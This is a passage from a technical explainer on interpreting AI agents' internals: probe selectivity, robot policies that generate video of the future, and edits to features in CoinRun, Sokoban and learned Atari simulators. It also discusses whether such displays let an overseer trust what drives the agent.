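The larger probe is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorizing random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore less informative about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

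Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because it makes the identity of each word easier to read.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret because control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Each word has a fixed random tag, which is easier to learn from a representation that identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that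 the method itself learned little.

The same would apply to pictures. An experimenter could assign an arbitrary symbol to each small square of the TwoRooms floor and train a decoder to draw the symbol for the agent's location. Success would show that the decoder can learn arbitrary associations, but also that the latent contains the agent's location.

### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against restricting probes at all. They define the purpose of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe q gives a lower bound on it:

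I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the property in bits, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprisal at the correct answer. A better probe has a lower average surprisal, so its bound is closer to the true value. On this view, a weak probe underestimates the information, and a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the property.

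This argument doesn't justify trusting a sharp picture, because a viewer may find a confident guess more convincing even though it lowers the bound. In the example with two possible places for the ball, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that gives each place a probability of 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit, so the bound is correctly zero. A probe that always gives the left place a probability of 99% has an average surprise of about 3.3 bits, so its bound is about −2.3 bits. The bound must also be calculated on new data, since a probe can memorize its training examples.

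Pimentel and colleagues also point out a limit of their approach. A language model's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, and under a mild assumption it contains exactly as much. A sufficiently strong probe could then recover all of that information, whatever the model had learned. They therefore measure the gain over a simpler representation that identifies each word without its context. Their estimate of the information about parts of speech was higher for the language model BERT than for this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

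The disagreement is partly about what the decoder is meant to test. An overseer who wants to know whether the ball's position is anywhere in a latent should use the strongest decoder available and test it on new frames. If the aim is to learn whether the position is easy to read, the overseer has to penalize stronger decoders. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise, which is to measure how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the representation, including the bits needed for the probe itself. This method needs less tuning than selectivity does.

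In LeWorldModel, a linear probe's estimates of the block's angle in Push-T have a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle, while a small neural network's estimates reach 0.990. Some of the information about the angle is therefore present but not available to a linear readout.

### Details that the agent ignores

A decoded picture can mislead even when every detail in it comes from the latent, as with the toy Pong player. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder that recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from an image classifier's 1,000 class scores. The classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, and much of the information the decoder used could therefore change without changing the answer.

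The same can happen in LePlanner, which measures the distance to its goal as the average squared difference between two latents of 192 numbers each. Suppose one number is 0 when a wall is grey and 0.01 when it is blue, and nothing else in the latent depends on the colour. A decoder can learn to multiply that number by 100 and paint the right colour every time. But predicting the wrong colour adds only 0.01² / 192, or about 0.0000005, to the distance. In the Push-T plan that Bansal and colleagues decoded, the final distance was about 0.03, nearly 60,000 times as large.

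LeWorldModel's training discourages such faint signals by pushing latents to vary equally in all directions, but many other models lack this constraint. With those models, the decoded wall could be accurate in every frame and pass every control for the decoder's contribution. Only changing the wall's colour in the latent would reveal that the colour had almost no effect on the plan.

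## Robot policies that generate video of the future before acting

LePlanner does not use its decoders for control, but some recent robot policies generate a video of the future while they choose an action. Whether that video serves as the policy's plan depends on how the network connects it to the action.

Researchers call these policies world action models. Engineers usually start with a video generator trained on large collections of ordinary video, then train it on robot demonstrations to predict both the upcoming camera images and the robot's movements. The network makes both predictions by turning random noise into a plausible result in a series of small steps, as π0.5 does for its movements. A decoder then converts the video latents into frames. Like other generated samples, these frames can look sharp even when the outcome is uncertain.

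### How the video and the action connect

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six designs that differ in what the video and action tokens can read.

| Design | Connection | Can the video influence the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | The network learns both predictions, but neither reads the other | No |
| Action to video | The network predicts the video from the action | No |
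| Video to action | The network works out the action from the predicted video | Yes |
| Joint | The network removes the noise from both together | Yes |
| Bidirectional | The video and the action read each other | Yes |
| Causally interleaved | Video and action alternate in time order, and each reads what came before | Yes |

In the video-to-action design, an inverse dynamics model works out the movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also describes policies that use intermediate features of the video network and never finish the video. A "yes" in the table means only that influence is possible, because a trained network might not use a connection that its design allows. Someone who sees only the video can't tell which design produced it.

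### Accuracy, consistency and causal use

Suppose a robot faces a red cup and a blue cup. Its video shows the gripper lifting the red cup, the policy outputs a movement towards the red cup, and the gripper lifts it. The video doesn't establish that the policy pictured this result and acted to bring it about, though a viewer would naturally conclude that it did. An action-to-video policy would produce the same video after choosing the red cup from the camera image alone.

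| Property | What the experimenter compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The predicted frames and the frames recorded after the robot acts |
| Consistency | The movement shown in the video and the movement the policy proposes |
| Causal use | The actions the policy chooses before and after someone changes the video |

A video can be consistent without being accurate, for example if the cup slips out of the gripper. It can also guide the action and still turn out wrong. And, as with the red cup, it can be accurate and consistent without affecting the action.

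### Comparing the video with what happens next

*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that generates video and movements together on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The policy had learned from 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes. It succeeded in 86.98% of trials in such scenes, but in 48.10% when the backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height were randomized.

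The policy predicts one short chunk of movements at a time, along with the matching video. After the robot carried out a chunk, the researchers compared the predicted camera frame with the real one using two measures. These were LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a trained image network, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the squared pixel error in decibels. For the signal-to-noise ratio, they also compared the predictions with a simple baseline that repeats the last observed frame. In successful episodes in clean scenes, the predictions beat the baseline by a median of 9.6 decibels, which corresponds to about a ninth of the baseline's squared error.

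They then grouped the episodes by their average LPIPS error. In clean scenes, the success rate was between 86% and 96% in every group except the one with the largest errors, which contained only 6% of the episodes. In randomized scenes, it fell from 85% in the group with the smallest errors to 27% in the group with the largest, which contained a third of the episodes.

A robot that is already failing may create scenes that are hard to predict, which could explain the link between prediction error and failure. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the first 100 steps of each randomized episode. Episodes with accurate predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so prediction error is a useful warning sign in unfamiliar scenes. But this doesn't show that better videos lead to better actions, because a network that misreads a cluttered scene may get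 both wrong.

A mismatch between the predicted video and the observed scene can be a poor guide to when a robot should plan again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, tested rules that make a robot replan when the observed scene no longer resembles the predicted one. In randomized RoboTwin scenes, the robot succeeded in 85.4% of trials when the rule compared latents and 85.1% when it compared pixels, but in 87.4% when it simply carried out 64 movements before each new plan. They explain that a visible deviation may be harmless, while a slight change in the gripper's contact with an object can ruin the plan. They also trained a small network to predict whether the remaining movements would still work, given the latest image, the predicted video and the instruction. With this network, the robot succeeded in 88.2% of trials.

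### Comparing the video with the action

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, propose a measure called action-state consistency,

c = exp(−0.1 d),

where d is the mean squared difference between the predicted latent and the latent of the frame that the robot observes after carrying out the predicted action. A perfect match scores 1. Despite its name, the measure compares the video with the outcome, so it is closer to a measure of accuracy. A low score may mean that the video never fitted the action, or that the two fitted each other and the object slipped.

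Ruan and colleagues applied it to Cosmos-Policy, which generates video and action jointly, and LingBot-VA, which infers the action from the video. Successful episodes generally scored higher than failed ones. A simple classifier given only the task-adjusted score separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are too favourable because the researchers left out the tasks in which failed episodes had the higher average score.

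Turning on a tap was one of those tasks. The robot had stalled in many of the failures, and a still scene is easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this "background collapse". GreenWAM guards against it by comparing the prediction with a baseline that repeats the last frame. When the scene is still, the baseline is also nearly perfect, so the prediction gets little credit.

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, compare the video directly with the proposed action before the robot moves. They train an inverse dynamics model on recorded demonstrations, apply it to the generated video, and check whether it recovers the movements that the policy proposes. If L is the average difference between the two sets of movements, in standard deviations of the training data, and G is the share of time steps with the same gripper command, the score is

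½ exp(−L) + ½ G.

For example, if the movements differ by half a standard deviation on average and the gripper commands agree in 28 of 32 steps, the score is ½ × 0.61 + ½ × 0.875, or about 0.74.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the video will match what happens. In one example from Ahmed and colleagues, the video shows a banana staying near the gripper, but in the actual attempt the banana moves away. They expected such errors to be more common when the video and the action disagree. They tested this indirectly by having the policy generate four video-action pairs at each decision and carrying out the action from the highest-scoring pair.

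On a set of simulated tasks called RoboLab, the policy succeeded in 3 of 50 episodes without selection, 8 of 50 with selection by consistency alone, and 12 of 50 with two further scores added, one for smooth and permissible movements and one for progress on the task. The gain from consistency alone is small enough to be chance. In 2,000 episodes on LIBERO, the combined score raised success from 75.1% to 78.3%.

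Selecting actions in this way lets the videos affect what the robot does, even if the policy proposed each action without using them. The progress score depends on the last frame of each video, and leaving the score out changed 47.1% of the selections on RoboLab and 48.5% on LIBERO.

### Changing the video inside the policy

To find out whether a policy itself uses its video, Tang and colleagues first compared two pairs of designs, joint with unconnected and bidirectional with action-to-video. In each pair, only the first design gives the action access to the video. The policies with access did better by 16.14 and 14.93 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, object layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks used in training. They did worse by 2.33 and 4.00 points in the familiar setting, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid called RoboCasa-GR1.

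Tang and colleagues point out that these networks were trained separately, so comparing them can't establish what a given policy does with its video while acting. To test this, they changed the generated video inside the joint and bidirectional policies and kept everything else fixed.

The latent of the predicted future has two slots, one for an earlier part and one for a later part. In one test, the researchers mixed noise into both slots at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 while preserving each channel's mean and variance. In the other, they reversed the order of events by swapping the slots during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising steps. They kept the current frame the same in both tests. The table shows the results at the strongest levels.

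| Change to the video | Setting | Change in predicted actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Familiar and shifted | Under 1% | Nothing substantial |
| Reversed order | Familiar | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Reversed order | Shifted | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

The reversal is good evidence that the video affects the action in these policies, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from the order of events, and that the policies largely tolerate corruption of the exact content. The second conclusion is less secure, because tolerating this noise doesn't prove that a policy ignores the content.

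Even the strongest noise leaves much of the content in place. If a strength of s means replacing that share of the latent with independent noise of the same variance, the correlation between the corrupted latent and the original is

(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + s²),

which is 0.71 at s = 0.5. Large features survive better still. If the noise is independent from place to place, averaging over 16 positions reduces it to a quarter, so the network could still locate an arm that covers many positions. The means and variances of the channels, which the researchers deliberately preserved, may also carry information about the scene.

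These policies should also be good at extracting what they need from noisy video, because a network that denoises video and action together is trained on partly noisy video throughout, but never on futures that run backwards. Adding noise and reversing the video therefore differ in how familiar the disturbance is, as well as in what they disturb. Some of the damage from reversal may occur because reversed video is unfamiliar to the network.

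The reversal result itself depends on the content of the slots. The action can be written as f(A, B), where A is the content of the earlier slot and B that of the later one. If the policy ignored this content, f(A, B) and f(B, A) would be equal. Since they differ, the policy must use something that distinguishes A from B, perhaps the rough position of the arm. The noise test supports only the claim that fine visual detail matters little.

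The more important question for a viewer is whether the video determines which object the robot reaches for. To test this, an experimenter could replace the video with an equally realistic one, with its frames in the correct order, that shows the gripper going to the blue cup instead of the red one. If the arm still goes to the red cup, the video didn't determine that choice, though it may still influence how the arm moves.

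There is some evidence that a policy relies on different parts of its predicted future at different stages of a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the predicted future in five long tasks on a real robot. Disturbing the middle and distant parts had more effect on searching for an object and approaching it, while disturbing the near part had more effect on grasping and placing. An average over whole episodes could hide these differences.

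Tang and colleagues also ran a limited test on DROID, a large dataset of real robot recordings. A policy with the interleaved design predicted 53.78% of the recorded movement values to within 0.1, compared with 51.83% for the unconnected design. This agrees with the simulations, but the gap is small and no robot carried out the predictions.

### Policies that act without the video

Learning to predict video may improve a policy even if it never generates video when choosing actions. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, adding video prediction to the training raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 77.96% to 81.22%, though it lowered the rate on RoboCasa-GR1.

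*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the benefit of learning to predict video during training from the benefit of generating it at test time. Its policy learns to predict video during training, but its action tokens can never attend to the future video, and it generates no video at test time. The paper compared this policy with two variants that generate video before or while choosing an action, and with one that never learned to predict video. The table shows the success rates.

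| Policy | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and action generated jointly | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then action | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating no video at test time made little difference, but removing video from training lowered scores by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. On a real robot that folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to choose its movements, while the variant that generates the video first takes 810.

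An engineer could still run Fast-WAM's video branch and show the generated video to an overseer. The video and the action would start from the same encoded camera image, so the video would probably often show what the robot then did. But it couldn't be the robot's reason for acting, because no information passes from the video to the action. Similarly, the toy Pong player's value estimate forecasts the score without affecting the moves.

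The other two variants may still use their videos, because networks trained separately can reach the same success rate in different ways. The tests were also close to the training conditions, since the RoboTwin training data included 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings to compare policies that have access to a predicted future when choosing actions with policies that don't. The difference is large in less familiar conditions.

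| Test | Reads the future | Doesn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, seen only in videos without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap after training on DROID. In three simulated tasks in unseen environments, a policy that generated video before acting succeeded 96.7% of the time, while a Fast-WAM policy succeeded 9.2% of the time. On a real robot, the success rates were 80.0% and 13.3%.

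Information about the future can matter a great deal, but a policy may not need a finished video to get it. Zhou and colleagues took a policy that normally runs its video network ten times while choosing its movements, and stopped the network after fewer runs. After a single run, the video was still pure noise, yet on one group of LIBERO tasks the policy beat a policy without access to information about the future by 8.2 to 89.8 points, depending on the test. The other nine runs, which turn the noise into a clear video, added at most 1.8 points.

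The training objective suggests what the network computes in that first run. It learns to predict the difference ε − y between the noise ε and the true future y. Pure noise contains no information about y, so, like a decoder trained on squared error, the network does best by using the average of the possible futures:

ε − E[y | current image, instruction].

The policy computes the action from features that the network produces on the way to this average. If the robot could approach a cup from either side, the finished video shows it approaching from one, but the features that were enough to compute the action may not have specified a side. In Zhou and colleagues' policy, most of what makes the video convincing appears only after the network has computed the features used for the action.

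An average may not be enough for more varied data. Kapoor and colleagues report that policies trained on DROID fit the data poorly when they are given features computed from unrelated noise, and they argue that the policy needs information about which of the possible futures to bring about. Their system, iWAM, learns to link each sample of noise to one future, then gives the policy features from a single run of the video network. In simulation, it came close to the video-first policy's success rate with about a sixth of the delay, without producing a video.

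### A wrong result, correctly predicted

Fast-WAM can act well without generating a video, while GreenWAM can generate an accurate video and still act wrongly. Sidorov and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in clean scenes. In 19 of them, the video matched what happened, including the failure itself. They conclude that the policy "foresees what its actions do and still chooses the wrong ones". In one of these failures, the predicted frames showed the robot stacking blocks in the wrong order, which it then did. In others, they showed a block that the gripper never released or an object that landed beside its target.

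GreenWAM generates the video and the movements together, then carries out the movements. A person who foresaw the wrong order would probably stop, but GreenWAM has no step that compares the predicted result with the instruction and rejects the action if they don't match. So an accurate video of a mistake doesn't show that the policy checked the result and accepted it.

"Foresees" also suggests more than the review can show. Each video covers only one chunk of movements, so the wrong order may have become visible only when the robot was about to place the last block. The robot could have made the decisive mistake much earlier, by picking up the wrong block when no video extended far enough to show the consequences.

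In 13 of the 20 failures that the researchers reviewed in randomized scenes, by contrast, either the predicted scene departed from what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object and the video showed it doing so. In the second case, the video accurately predicted the grasp, but that doesn't show whether the video caused the wrong grasp or both resulted from the same misreading of the camera image.

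If the generated video is accurate, an overseer could still use it to stop the robot before it closes its gripper. To correct the policy, the overseer would also have to know why it chose the object it is reaching for, and finding that out requires an intervention.

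## Readings confirmed by intervention: CoinRun, Sokoban and learned game simulators

An intervention can also confirm a reading. If researchers think that part of a network's internal state represents an object and that the agent acts on it, they can edit that part and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Such tests have largely supported readings of agents that play CoinRun and Sokoban, but results for learned game simulators have been more mixed.

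### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player must avoid enemies, lava and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The program generates a new layout for every level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent that has no memory and chooses each move from a single 64 × 64 pixel image. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability that it will complete the level.

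The researchers computed saliency scores for a hidden layer instead of for the pixels. They applied Integrated Gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels at each position, and used all-zero activations as the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the network's actual value estimate and its estimate at that baseline. Positive scores are "good news" for the agent and negative scores are "bad news".

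To make thousands of scores readable, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table with a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction in the space of the 32 channels, and most were close to a single channel. The researchers named the patterns by looking at the frames in which each one was strongest. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

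Laying these features over the screen in different colours helped explain some of the agent's errors. In one game, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both examples explain changes in the value estimate, but not the agent's moves.

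The researchers therefore edited the network. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v. The policy and the value estimate both come after this layer, so the edit also tests whether the feature affects the agent's moves. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

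| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common without increasing other kinds of failure, while removing the enemy feature had no effect on buzzsaw collisions. General damage to the network would have made every kind of failure more common, so these results are strong evidence that the researchers named the features correctly and that the agent uses them to avoid those objects.

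Collisions with enemies moving right rose eightfold after the second edit, so Hilton and colleagues' report of no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities isn't quite right. They note that enemies can change direction, so some of these collisions may be with enemies that the agent failed to avoid before they turned round.

The buzzsaw edit also fell well short of blinding the agent to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point increase seen when the buzzsaws were invisible. Repeating the procedure brought this to about 50%, but the researchers couldn't go further without harming other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a viewer who saw no activity in the buzzsaw feature could not conclude that the agent had missed the buzzsaw.

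The edits also don't show that the scores have the right sign or size. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated objects cause this. Suppose coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, where the value estimate should rise by 2 points. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be the same, but in the second case a map would give the wall a negative score.

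### Varied levels and readable features

The method worked on only one layer, and only when the agent had trained on many different levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on just 100 levels, it completed more than 99.9% of them but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how much time was left. Its features also marked irrelevant background objects.

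Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis", that readable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough. To test it, two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

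The ratings also mix up plausibility and faithfulness. The researchers marked features down if the scores didn't make sense, for example if a background object seemed to matter. But an agent that has memorized its levels may use the background to tell where it is, so a faithful picture of that agent would get a low rating.

### Reading a route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays well without a built-in world model or search procedure. Its network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

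Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square from these numbers: the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The possible answers for both were up, down, left, right and never. The smaller version of the probe reads only the square's own 32 numbers, so with five answers it has 160 weights. The larger version reads a patch of 3 × 3 squares and has 1,440 weights.

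The small probe guards well against the decoder-capacity confound because it can't see the rest of the board and so can't work out a route by itself. When the researchers drew its predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into paths from the boxes to the targets, and that connection must come from the network.

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself, and these did far worse. Reading the larger patch helped the baseline probes much more than the probes on the network's state, which barely improved. This suggests that the network stores what it has computed about a square at that square. Predictions from the network's state also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if the network were still working out the route.

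### Editing the route

A linear probe computes a score for each answer k by multiplying the stored numbers g by a weight vector wₖ. To make the network represent a different answer for a square, Bush and colleagues added that vector to the square's numbers:

g ← g + wₖ.

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In some levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in others they were for pushing a box. At every step they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had set off along it. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

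An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates, averaged over five probes or five sets of random vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
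|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than the random ones, but the random ones often worked too, so a single successful edit would have been poor evidence. The random vectors' results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's route, so some of them must have worked very well. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it.

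Another experiment is harder to explain by disturbance, because the edits made the agent play better. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unless it had extra time before moving. When Bush and colleagues added the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the near box aside, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise failed.

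The results depended on the layer. At the second layer, editing the agent's route worked very well, but editing the box's route worked no better than using random vectors. The probes had decoded both kinds of information roughly equally well from all three layers. How well a probe decodes something from a layer is therefore a poor guide to what editing it there will do.

### Harder levels and better edits

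Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on their own network and on hard levels from a standard set. They object that most of the handcrafted levels don't require long-term planning. They raised the score for the desired direction to a fixed level and set the scores for the other answers to zero, rather than simply adding a vector, and then checked whether the next action changed accordingly.

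In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's channels one by one and found that many directly represent movement in a particular direction. These "path channels" can be read without a probe. The table compares edits based on the probes with edits to the channels.

| Edit | Box's direction | Agent's direction |
|---|---|---|
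| Probe, each alternative direction counted separately | 49.3% | 7.1% |
| Probe, success if any alternative works | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Path channels, success if any alternative works | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The more lenient count allows for the fact that some alternatives would ruin the puzzle, and the network tends to resist those.

The probe for the agent's direction predicted the agent's movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, but editing along it rarely changed them. Channel edits worked more than twice as often, so the failed probe edits are not enough to conclude that the network stores the agent's path without using it. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the path. A failed edit may therefore mean that the probe found the wrong direction in the latent.

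Even the channels for the agent's path worked only about half the time. According to the follow-up, they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves with and without pushing. This may also explain much of the difference from Bush and colleagues' near-perfect results, which came from levels where the agent had to walk some distance before reaching any box.

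The researchers found further evidence by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current screen. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

These experiments show that the network uses a stored route, but not how it finds one. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and rejects bad routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for comparing plans, and they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. The follow-up's analysis of the weights supports part of Bush and colleagues' view. It shows routes growing from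 both ends, dead ends being pruned and stronger routes suppressing weaker ones. Editing a finished route couldn't have revealed how the network built it.

### Probing learned simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied probes and edits to two world models that simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. For each quantity, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 10,000 frames.

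The table shows the results for Breakout, using the best layer for each quantity. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
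| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The small gaps between the linear and neural-network probes suggest that the simulators represent these quantities roughly linearly, but only in the best layers. In one of DIAMOND's later stages, the linear probe's R² for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27, while the neural-network probe's was 0.91.

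The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of what the simulators learned, because a probe can read both from the raw pixels just as well. The ball is a more interesting case, but its raw-pixel baseline is too weak. The baseline's R² of −1.31 is much worse than guessing the average, which is a sign of overfitting. A colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, more than the number of frames, so a linear probe can fit its training frames without learning to find the ball. Probes trained on shuffled labels also scored about −0.5, when a well-regularised probe would have scored about zero. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the simulators add.

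To find out whether IRIS uses these quantities, Zhang shifted its hidden state in Breakout along each probe's direction,

h′ = h + αŵ,

and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. The divergence had a correlation of about 0.97 with the size of the shift for the ball and the paddle, and Zhang concludes that this confirms functional use.

But almost any direction could give that result. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of α in any direction that affects the predictions. If α takes evenly spread values from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √15 / 4, which is also about 0.97. Zhang's experiment didn't test random directions for comparison. The divergence also measures only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Decoding the shifted predictions and locating the ball in them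 would be a much better test.

The changes were also small. A shift of 40 produced a divergence of 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but calls shifts along a single direction "a coarse intervention".

### One edit, twelve steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. Their world model receives noisy measurements of two discs that move and collide in a box, and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. They wanted a single change to this state to make the model predict the future in which one disc had a different velocity.

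The researchers first showed the model the changed velocity as an ordinary observation and confirmed that it could then predict what would happen. For 1,024 examples, they recorded the difference between the hidden states with and without the changed velocity. They extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They also fitted a simple formula that calculates how far to move along each direction, given the state of the discs and the requested change.

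In the test, they added the calculated edit once, at step 7, and let the model run for 12 more steps without any observations. One or two dimensions were not enough, but four were. They did not test three, and the next number they tried after four was eight.

They then fixed every setting and repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. The table shows how often the predicted future met all the criteria, including that the edit changed the right things and left the others alone.

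| Model | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model failed the test for cases without a collision, but Liu and Chen had required in advance that only two of the three models succeed. Random edits of the same length failed in all three. Edits meant for the other disc or another time also failed to produce the intended future. The same four directions also worked for changes to both components of a disc's velocity, although the formula had been fitted only to changes in one.

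Edits to a disc's position, by contrast, failed the controls. The intended edit passed the basic test in all three development models, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. The criterion was evidently loose enough to accept the unedited future. The edits also failed the check against editing the wrong disc in every model. Without these controls, position would have looked like another success. Liu and Chen point out that the failure doesn't mean the model lacks information about position.

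Velocity information can be put into the model through four of its 192 dimensions, but this doesn't show that the model keeps it there. By their estimate, less than 3% of the edit's effect was still within those dimensions one step later, because the model had spread it through the rest of the hidden state. The models had also seen such sudden velocity changes in training, which may have made the models easier to edit.

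### States that the network never visits

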